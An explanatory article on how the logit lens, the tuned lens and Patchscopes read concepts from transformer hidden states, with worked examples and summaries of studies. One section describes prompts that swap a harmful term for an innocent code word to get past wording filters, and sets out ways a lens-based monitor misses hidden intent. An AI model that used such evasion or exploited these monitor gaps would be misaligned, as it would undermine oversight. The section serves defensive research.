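# Locating hidden concepts across transformer layers with the logit lens and Patchscopes

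## Hidden states, layers and what it means for a concept to emerge

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, revises those numbers through a stack of layers, and converts the final numbers into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens (2020) and Patchscopes (2024) are tools for interpreting the unlabeled numbers in between. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the numbers at a middle layer. A Patchscope copies the numbers into a second prompt and has the model generate text about them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use such tools to ask at which layer a concept appears. An answer like "layer 15" can mean several different things, and understanding any of them requires knowing what a layer holds.

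### From a token to a prediction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are usually several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table called the embedding.

From there on, every layer adds something to the vector. The picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The value of that vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. If $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, a layer performs two additions, here in the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues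 (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(The formulas leave out the normalisation that rescales the vector before each step.) Because each step adds its output to the hidden state, the hidden state at any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

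Attention is the one part of a layer that moves information between tokens. At position $t$, each of several parallel attention heads takes a weighted average over positions and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W_V h_s$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what a head copies and in what form it arrives. The weights $a_{t,s}$ come from comparing a "query" computed from $h_t$ with a "key" computed from $h_s$, so a head can copy a lot from one earlier token and almost nothing from its neighbour. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately, then transforms what has arrived. Barez and colleagues describe attention as routing information and MLPs as reworking features and recalling facts, though they rightly qualify this with "primarily" and "often".

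After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A word whose score is 2 higher than another's is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, regardless of the other words' scores. Both probabilities may still be tiny, since the probabilities of all words in the vocabulary sum to 1.

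This output step runs at every position. For a twelve-token prompt the model computes twelve predictions of a next word, and a chat program discards the first eleven. (Participants in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students found this confusing, and they were in good company.)

### The grid of layers and positions

The hidden states can be arranged in a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, with the embeddings at the bottom and the output at the top. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer built around this grid. Its test model, Gemma-3-4B-it, is a small open model from Google with 34 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 2,560 numbers. A sentence of eight tokens therefore fills 272 cells above the embedding row, which together hold about 700,000 numbers.

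Information can travel straight up a column of the grid, along the residual stream, or up and to the right, when attention at a later token reads from an earlier one. The condition $s \le t$ under the sum, known as the causal mask, prevents information from moving left. A hidden state at any depth therefore depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Each cell in the bottom row depends on its own token alone, and each higher row adds a mixture of cells from the row below, taken from the same or earlier positions, so the same limit holds all the way up. When Zahedi and colleagues edit a cell and rerun the model, the only other cells that change are in higher rows, in the same column or further right.

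A human reader uses the end of a sentence to interpret its beginning, but the hidden state at an early word is computed without the words that follow it. This is easy to forget when looking at a finished grid.

### One vector, two meanings

The sentences "She put out some cheese for the mouse" and "She put in new batteries for the mouse" end in the same token, so the embedding layer gives that token the same vector in both. The token's hidden states must then diverge in some later layer, because "mouse" means a rodent in the first sentence and a computer accessory in the second. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) is the source of the example word, and pairs a mouse that a cat chases with a wireless one.

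The shared starting vector need not be neutral between the two. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) recounts a model by Arora and collaborators, worked out for word vectors that ignore context, in which the vector of a word is roughly an average over its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

$$v_{\text{mouse}} \approx p_{\text{rodent}}\, v_{\text{rodent}} + p_{\text{device}}\, v_{\text{device}}$$

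In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, a word seems to start with the same representation whatever it means in context. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the model's hidden states into statistically distinctive directions, labels them by hand, and tracks four uses of "bank" in one paragraph, two financial and two about a river. At the embedding stage, all four uses show identical directions, and "Bank, Mortgage" is among the strongest labels even for the river banks.

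In higher layers, the hidden state also reflects the context. After a mention of a river and the words "sitting on the grassy", labels such as "Water" join the mixture. The fourth "bank" still carries labels like "Financial" and "Investment", even though it refers to a bank "of earth holding the river in place". The earth and the river come after the word, and the earlier part of the sentence mentions only a bank with vaults, so the model has not made a mistake. The running example puts cheese and batteries before "mouse" for this reason. In "The mouse ate the cheese", the hidden states at "mouse" contain no information about the later "cheese" at any layer.

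Scott and colleagues measured the cosine distance between hidden states of the same word in paired contexts, a distance that is 0 when two vectors point the same way. For words like "mouse" used in two different senses, the distance in GPT-2 Small averaged 0.06 in the early layers, 0.19 in the middle and 0.15 near the top. Larger models showed the same rise and partial fall. A change of word order cannot explain the rise, because in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B the median distance was 0.55 for words with two unrelated meanings and 0.22 for words in a reordered sentence. The next-word predictions that the logit lens gives for the two contexts, however, kept moving apart up to the top layer, so where two meanings are furthest apart depends on whether one compares hidden states or predictions.

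### What "emerges at layer 15" can mean

Suppose somebody reports that the rodent meaning emerges at layer 15. How deep that is depends on the model. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so it has no layer 15, while layer 15 is about halfway through Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers and less than a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-32B's 64. The report also needs to specify a token position, or column, because each hidden state belongs to both a token and a layer, and "rodent" may appear at "mouse" at one layer and at a later token at another. Even with the model and column specified, the statement could mean any of three things.

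Saying that a concept emerges at a layer may mean that it becomes *readable* there, so that a readout fixed in advance can detect it. For example, the logit lens might give the word "rodent" a high probability at layer 15 but not at earlier layers. This result depends on both the hidden state and the tool, so a different tool may identify a different layer.

Emergence may mean that the concept is *recoverable*, so that a better readout could find it at that layer even if the usual one does not. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, the architecture gives the residual stream no fixed basis, meaning that nothing settles in advance which direction stands for which concept. A middle layer can use any direction that the layers after it are able to read, and only the last layer has to match the unembedding. Zahedi and colleagues tested prompts such as one asking for the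 capital of the state containing Dallas. At the city's token, the state was among the logit lens's top five words from a median layer of 22. The Jacobian lens, which first maps the hidden state through the average linear effect of the later layers, found it in the same vectors from layer 7. Anything a fixed tool can read is recoverable, so the layer where the tool first finds a concept is only an upper limit on where the concept becomes recoverable.

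The claim is nearly empty unless we limit what counts as "some better readout". No readout can tell the two uses of "mouse" apart in the embedding row, because their vectors are equal. But one layer up, attention may have added some information about "cheese", and an elaborate enough decoder could learn that "mouse" plus "cheese" means a rodent. The decoder would then be doing the disambiguation that the model had not yet done. Researchers commonly restrict the readout to a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to detect some property.

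Or the report may mean that the model *uses* the concept, so that its computation from layer 15 onwards draws on the rodent meaning. This is usually what people want to know. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from represented information to used information as a separate inference, and points out that neuroscience encountered the same gap. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

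A readout only observes a hidden state, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information there. Activation patching can begin to test this. It replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the hidden state from another run, usually at the same layer and position, and lets the remaining layers continue. If the output shifts towards that of the other run, the copied state carried something that the later computation uses. In the mouse example, one would copy the state at "mouse" from the cheese sentence into the batteries sentence and see whether the continuation turns to animals. At the embedding row the two states are identical, so patching cannot change the output. Any effect higher up therefore comes from context that the column has taken in. Because patching copies the whole vector, however, an effect would not show whether "rodent" or something else in the vector caused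 it.

### Readable without use, and use without readability

A concept can be readable but unused because of the transformer's architecture. The last layer's hidden state at "mouse" is used only to predict the next word. If the prompt continues for another page and ends in a question, no layer remains to carry that state's contents to the answer, so later tokens can use only information from earlier layers at "mouse". A lens may read "rodent" in the last layer with near certainty even though that state doesn't affect the answer.

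Lower layers can leave information in the residual stream that no later layer uses. Because layers only add to the stream, a contribution stays there until another one cancels it. In the Dallas prompts, "Texas" is readable at both the city's token and the last token, but Zahedi and colleagues could reliably redirect the answer to another state's capital only from the city's token. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for models that process nested brackets. A probe recovers the nesting depth, yet deleting the directions it relies on barely changes the model's behaviour. This kind of test, called amnesic probing, comes from Elazar and colleagues in 2021, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits it with making explicit the distinction between what a probe can decode and what the model uses.

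The reverse case is possible because the residual stream has no fixed basis. Later layers read it through their own matrices, which need not share directions with the rows of the unembedding. Since the model doesn't need to output the word "rodent", it could use the rodent meaning in the state at "mouse" to make "squeaked" likelier than "clicked" without ever holding anything that the unembedding would decode as "rodent".

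Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that the information a probe can decode from a hidden state may differ from the information the network uses. They studied a vision transformer that counts simple shapes in an image. In its middle layers, swapping the hidden state at one object could change the count, although a linear probe recovered little about the count from such states. In the final layers, the probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but swapping had no effect. This is good evidence that such mismatches can occur, but poor evidence of how often they do, because the images were synthetic and the network was not a language model.

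### When the surface word is harmless

The stakes are low in the mouse example, but a prompt can also set up an ordinary word as a stand-in for something dangerous, much as smugglers might talk about "parcels", and then ask for help using that word. A filter that checks the wording won't flag the request. If the model's later layers use the harmful meaning, the reply may give real help with the harmful thing in the same innocent vocabulary. The hidden states at the word's position are then one of the few places where the two meanings could be told apart before the model writes anything. Barez and colleagues list detecting intents that outputs conceal among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

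There is good reason to think that models use concepts they do not write. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports finding a set of these concepts in Claude that causally affect its performance on some tasks. When "France" is active among them, for example, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also reports that most of what the model does, including grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve these concepts, so a tool that reads them covers a limited share of the computation.

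A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a lens read a harmful word would have both mismatches. It could raise an alarm over a leftover, which is why Barez and colleagues want a targeted intervention to check whether a detection is a false alarm. It could also raise no alarm while later layers use a harmful meaning stored along a direction the lens does not pick up. An intervention that runs only after an alarm cannot catch this second failure.

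## The logit lens: reading a middle layer with the model's output layer

The simplest way to get words out of a middle layer is to run the model's output step early. The logit lens applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and softmax to the hidden state after some earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens needs no training and no second prompt, and the Patchscopes framework includes it as a special case. For each cell in the grid, the formula gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual display, which prints the most probable word in each cell and shows a number with it, such as that word's probability. To follow one concept, a researcher can instead pick a word in advance, such as "rodent", and plot its probability at each layer.

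What the formula leaves out matters for everything that follows. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the final hidden state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. It shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

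At the last layer nothing remains to be added, so the lens must reproduce the model's output. Comparing the two can therefore reveal mistakes in an implementation of the lens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports one such mistake: its first version normalised the last layer's state twice. The corrected version checks the match on every prompt.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The post examines the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its main test text is the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

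In the first few layers, the top words were sometimes nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses that later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for some layers and then a comma, but never "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final top word usually ranked high, even where it was not yet first.

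The top guess can match the answer at one layer, change at a later layer, and then change back, so "the layer where the answer appears" is ambiguous. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes the layer where the top guess first matches the answer from the layer where that guess becomes final. The position of the relevant information in the prompt affects both.

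Nobody trains the middle layers to suit the unembedding, so it isn't obvious that the lens should work. Nostalgebraist offers two reasons why it might. First, a layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave a vector alone, and the stream tends to keep the same coordinates unless something changes them. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. These reasons suggest only a tendency, and later work found models in which it is weak.

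### From the current token to the next one

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the hidden state at "mouse" decodes to "mouse" at the bottom of the stack. At the top, the state at the same position decodes to the model's prediction for the next token. Somewhere in between, the state must switch from representing the current token to representing the next one.

In nostalgebraist's plots, the input seemed to vanish after the first layer. From then on, the lens's distribution looked more like the final output than the input, and the current token almost never had the highest probability again. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output around the middle layers.

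Part of that jump came from the measure. The post compared distributions by their KL divergence, which gives different values depending on which of the two distributions one starts from. When measured from the input's side, as two commenters suggested, the jump was smaller. The current token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000. Rare words were preserved best. In a text that used the words "when people say plasma" twice, the first "plasma" stayed strikingly well preserved in its own column. At the second "say", where the model correctly predicted "plasma", the lens showed the word only in the last layers. The model must have kept the word in some usable form until then, but not as a top guess.

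In other models, the lens's top words do shift from the current token to the next token in the middle layers. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to 1,000 text sequences in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, and counted how often each of the two tokens was among the top five words. The current token appeared more often in the early layers, and the next token appeared more often from around layer 17. In between, most states in their worked example decoded to junk like "lenker" and "AnchorStyles". The timing also varied from token to token. In a passage on the Fourier transform, "into" had disappeared from its own position by layer 7, while "musical" was still the top word at its position at layer 20. Similarity measures in a Llama and a Mistral model showed the same kind of transition at other depths. So nostalgebraist's puzzle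 has no single answer for all transformers.

The logit lens can therefore miss a hidden concept. At "mouse", its output should shift from "mouse" towards likely next words, such as "trap" or a full stop. "Rodent" is neither the current word nor a likely next one. Zahedi and colleagues say the logit lens finds "Texas" at "Dallas" only in late layers for this reason, since it reads what a cell is about to predict. Reading at a position where the word of interest would be a natural next word, such as the end of a question, can help, but that position holds only what attention has carried there.

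In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) show that what the lens recovers depends heavily on the token position. They trained small transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly, and had them follow chains of relations from one entity to the next. In one design, the lens recovered the correct intermediate entity every time at the delimiter where the model gives its answer, but seldom at the relation tokens. Someone who looked only at the relation tokens would wrongly conclude that this model computes no intermediate steps. In another design, the intermediate entities became readable at the relation tokens, one after another along the chain. Some then became less readable again, so they report the peak at each position.

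### A rotation in two dimensions

Nostalgebraist also described how the lens could fail completely. If a model did the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors at every layer, the lens would return nonsense even though all the information was still there.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose that hidden states consist of two numbers, that the vocabulary has three words, and that there is no normalisation. Let the rows of the unembedding be

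$$\text{cheese} = (2, 0), \qquad \text{battery} = (0, 2), \qquad \text{the} = (1, 1)$$

A middle layer produces the state $(1.0, 0.2)$ for a sentence about cheese. Multiplying it by each row gives scores of 2.0 for "cheese", 0.4 for "battery" and 1.2 for "the". Softmax turns these into

$$p_{\text{cheese}} = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.4} + e^{1.2}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.49 + 3.32} \approx 0.61$$

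For a sentence about batteries, the state is $(0.3, 1.2)$, and the same steps give "battery" a probability of 0.64, so the lens works here too.

Now suppose the layer stores the same content rotated by 90 degrees, so that every state $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The cheese state is then $(-0.2, 1.0)$.

| Hidden state | Scores (cheese, battery, the) | P(cheese) | P(battery) | P(the) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
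| Cheese, $(1.0, 0.2)$ | 2.0, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Battery, $(0.3, 1.2)$ | 0.6, 2.4, 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Cheese, rotated, $(-0.2, 1.0)$ | −0.4, 2.0, 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Battery, rotated, $(-1.2, 0.3)$ | −2.4, 0.6, −0.9 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

After the rotation, the lens gives "battery" for both sentences, with more confidence than before. The distance between the two states is unchanged, so a linear probe trained on this layer could separate them just as easily. Rotating the three unembedding rows by the same 90 degrees would restore the original readings. Trained lenses and the Jacobian lens are attempts to find such a correction for each layer of a real model.

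For a model to output "cheese" from the state $(-0.2, 1.0)$, the later layers would have to add $(1.2, -0.8)$, which takes the stream back to $(1.0, 0.2)$. The lens sets the sum of the later layers' additions to zero, so it gives "battery". This is what the model would output if it stopped at this layer, but it is not what the layer represents.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) deliberately uses the plain logit lens instead of a trained one, because it aims to measure how close each layer's state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. The plain lens suits that purpose, but a low reading doesn't show that the concept is missing from the layer.

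The logit lens fails when a concept's direction differs between a middle layer and the last, and directions in real models do change with depth. Rotating the whole residual stream, from the embedding to the unembedding, would be harmless because the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotation, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, citing Elhage and colleagues, and the lens would rotate with everything else. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the directions of 17 concepts across 29 models at the start and end of the layers where each concept takes shape. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Without any rotation, the method would have given about 0.970.

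The exact figure deserves some caution because it depends on how finely the method divides the layers into regions. A direction can turn less within a narrow region. But the gap between 0.285 and 0.970 is too large to be explained by noise in the estimates.

### A forbidden word, layer by layer

Despite this, researchers widely use the lens, and it gives orderly results in the upper layers of many models. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, for example, follows a single word through every layer and compares two outcomes.

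The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, such as a question about the capital of France. The model received each prompt twice, once plainly and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. If its most probable answer contained the word anyway, the prompt counted as a failure. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

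The probability that the model gives the forbidden word without the instruction varies between prompts, and a simple comparison of failures with successes would mostly pick up that difference. Rana therefore compares prompts for which this probability is similar. The clearest group is the 903 prompts for which it is at least 0.8. Rana applies the lens at the position where the answer begins.

The word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 in all conditions, then climbed from layer 22. Without the instruction, the curves for later failures and later successes rose almost identically, ending at 0.94 and 0.93. With the instruction, the probability kept rising in failures and ended at 0.86, while in successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

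The model had the forbidden word in its prompt, so the word's own column contained it long before layer 22. The long stretch of the curve is flat partly because the lens was reading a different column. Softmax flattens it further. If a word has a probability of one in a million and its score rises by 5 while other scores stay the same, it becomes about 150 times as probable, but the curve still looks like zero on a plot from 0 to 1. The last layers make very large changes to the score. At layer 27 alone, the MLP added 12.4 to the word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. A steep rise in probability can therefore be the end of a build-up that began in earlier layers.

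Rana's patching results suggest that something had begun before the lens's curves started to rise. In a subset of 250 prompts, Rana replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the state from the run without the instruction. This had no effect below layer 18. From layer 20, two layers before the curves started to rise, it lowered the word's final probability in failures by at least 0.05.

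### A correct count that loses at the end

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens to counting the letters in a word, a task that language models are notoriously bad at. A typical prompt asks how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had to answer 1, 2 or 3, and most did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1.

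Linear probes, trained separately for each layer, nevertheless recovered the count from the word's last token with more than 80 per cent accuracy at most layers, including on words outside their training data. They could recover it even when the model then answered incorrectly.

To find where the correct count lost out, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrongly answered prompts and used the lens to track the gap

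$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

before and after each attention step. The gap opened at the very end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer accounted for about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer for 9 and its MLP for 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP did nearly all of it, with about 7.5 points. The paper calls this suppression and attributes it to a "negative circuit".

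"Early encoding, late suppression" claims somewhat more than the trace can support. The evidence for early encoding comes from the probes, which were most accurate at the counted word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model answers, their accuracy stayed below 80 per cent, so some of the information had been lost by then. The evidence for late suppression is weaker because every prompt in the sample ended in a wrong answer, so the gap between the wrong and correct counts had to be positive at the last layer. The gap also widens if the wrong count gains probability while the correct one stays level. The trace shows reasonably well where the wrong answer overtakes the correct one. To show that the last layers push the correct answer down, one would want the correct count's own curve, and ideally a comparison with correctly answered prompts, like Rana's comparison of failures and successes.

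### Noise, silent models and favoured words

Both of those studies draw their conclusions from the upper layers, and there are good reasons to distrust the lens's output in the lower ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top guesses in early layers are mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The most likely explanation is that these guesses are more or less arbitrary, since tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand and an arbitrary guess would usually be one of them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, avoids the problem by using the lens only on the last ten layers.

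In some models the lens still fails at much later layers. Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model in the style of GPT-3. Nostalgebraist had already had trouble with this family in 2021 and proposed running the model's last layer before the output step, which only partly helped. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top word was often the current token in more than half of the layers. The same formula may therefore measure different things in different models.

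Belrose and colleagues also showed that the lens favours some words over others whatever the text. They averaged the model's final probability for each word $v$ over a large body of text, giving $p(v)$, did the same with the lens's probabilities at layer $\ell$, giving $q_\ell(v)$, and measured the mismatch in bits:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

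An unbiased lens would score 0. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens's average probabilities were typically 16 to 32 times too low for the words the model tends to predict. The outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

The dropped sum explains how such a bias can arise. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the later layers add $(0.5, 0)$ on every prompt. The state $(0.6, 0.8)$ then ends up at $(1.1, 0.8)$, and the model predicts "cheese". The lens decodes only $(0.6, 0.8)$ and gives "battery". Because it omits this constant contribution, it underrates "cheese" on every prompt. A second cause is that a few coordinates of the hidden state can have a far higher variance than the rest, and these coordinates differ between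 layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. The final normalisation and the unembedding fit the last layer's statistics, so they may distort states from layers with different statistics.

A known bias makes the lens's curves partly predictable. If the lens gives "cheese" too low a probability at layer 10 on every prompt, that probability will tend to rise in later layers, and the rise isn't evidence that the model has just computed something new. Belrose and colleagues compare this to a bettor whose opinions always shift in a predictable direction, and who would lose money to anyone who noticed.

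Comparing two words doesn't remove the problem, since the bias may favour one of them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested this with language models that receive images through an added adapter. On six photographs that contained a cat and no dog, the lens rated "dog" above "cat" on the cat's image patches until about layer 45. Without these photographs, "dog" winning on real dogs at layer 30 would have looked like a success. To correct for the bias, the paper subtracted how often "dog" won on cats from how often it won on dogs. By that measure, the logit lens was weak and unstable below about layer 50, dropping to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43.

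The lens gives probabilities for single tokens, so it cannot directly give one for a word of several tokens, such as "Colosseum". Many studies use the first token's probability instead, but that token may also begin other words. In Rana's strong-pull successes, the instruction lowered the probability of the complete forbidden word by 0.90 on average, so at most 0.10 can have remained. Yet the lens's curve for the word's first token ended at 0.22, so at least half of that must belong to answers that start the same way and continue differently. Rana repeated the main analyses on the 1,071 prompts whose target is normally a single token, and the results held up.

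*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses only single-token labels, because combining several tokens turns an exact reading into an approximation. This restriction is easy to meet with "yes" and "no" but harder with the names of dangerous substances, which tend to be long and rare. Capital letters and leading spaces also have to be tracked, because "mouse", "Mouse" and " mouse" can be three different tokens, each with its own probability.

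### What an unreadable layer leaves open

If the lens gives "rodent" a negligible probability at some layer, the concept may be absent. It may also be in another column or lie along another direction, as in the rotation example, or along one that is orthogonal to every relevant row of the unembedding. If the two-dimensional states had a third coordinate and all three rows had a zero there, a layer could write any amount of information into that coordinate without changing the lens's output.

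Something similar happens when models count objects. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Linear probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ of up to 0.997, where 1 would be perfect. But the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to the unembedding rows for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. When Garcia applied the logit lens to layer 35, the last of 36 counting from 0, the correct digit had a median rank of about 55,000.

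The probe results on their own would be less than conclusive. The probes worked on averages over all the tokens that mention the counted thing, and they reached 0.977 already at layer 0. Some of that success may come from the experimenter, who told the probe which tokens to average. The more convincing evidence is an experiment on the readout. Garcia left every hidden state as it was and retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9. With the choice restricted to those digits, accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent. Since nothing below the unembedding had changed, the information must have been in the final hidden states all along, where the original rows missed it. (The repair was useless for ordinary text generation, where accuracy was zero. Garcia offers it as a diagnosis.)

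Gemma-2-9B shows a milder version of the same gap. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tracked the correct answers to analogy questions in this model with both a linear probe and the logit lens, and the probe's curve typically rose at an earlier layer.

Positive readings are more trustworthy, at least for some questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps of written reasoning, checking whether the hidden state at each step already contained the correct answer. At middle layers, the two tools agreed on 75.6 per cent of the steps. In all the remaining cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. However, that comparison tests for one correct answer. A lens that rarely gives a false answer from a whole vocabulary can still give the wrong one of two words, as it did with "dog" on the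 photographs of cats.

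## Lenses that correct for change between layers

The logit lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing. Two newer lenses correct the hidden state for those layers before applying the unembedding. The tuned lens (2023) learns its correction by training, and the Jacobian lens (2026) computes one from the model's derivatives. Both can produce recognisable words at layers where the logit lens gives nonsense. But they often produce different words, and the layer at which a concept first appears can depend heavily on the lens used.

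### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens in two steps. The later layers' updates need not average out to zero, so they first replaced the zero in the logit lens with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer. To correct for directions that change with depth, they then added a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

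Multiplying by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adding a constant $b_\ell$ is an affine map, and each part can correct one of the two failures in the earlier two-dimensional example. If the later layers always add $(0.5, 0)$, $b_\ell$ can add the same amount. If a middle layer stores everything rotated by 90 degrees, $A_\ell$ can undo the rotation by turning $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$. This takes the rotated cheese state $(-0.2, 1.0)$ back to $(1.0, 0.2)$, and the probability of "cheese" returns to 0.61.

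Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(L)} \,\|\, p^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}}\big)\Big]$$

Each map is trained to match the model's own prediction, even where the text continues differently. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a lens trained on the actual next word could learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Each map starts as the identity, which initially makes it a logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

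In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning its predictions fitted real text better. It was also far less biased towards particular words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions well below layer 21, where the logit lens had given none. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, as one would expect if directions turn gradually from layer to layer. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On one of two test sets they did about as well as maps trained on Vicuna directly, and on the other the extra divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte.

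### The answer in place of the steps

These results all measure how well the lens predicts the model's output, but a hidden concept is often something the model will not output. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to a spider and from the spider to 8. If a middle state at the last token holds "spider", a researcher would like the lens to show it, but the training objective penalises the lens for doing so because the model's next word is "8".

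The mathematics makes the problem plain. Among all possible readouts, the one that minimises the training objective is

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[p^{(L)} \mid h_\ell = h\big],$$

the average of the model's final predictions over all contexts that produce the state $h$. If contexts with "spider" in the state tend to end in "8", the ideal tuned lens gives "8". An affine map only approximates this ideal, so some intermediate concepts survive, but better training would leave fewer of them.

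Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number its layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of its depth. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in its list at some layers. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Across six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of them than either of the other lenses. It recovered almost none on two kinds, where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break and the next token gives little information about the concept.

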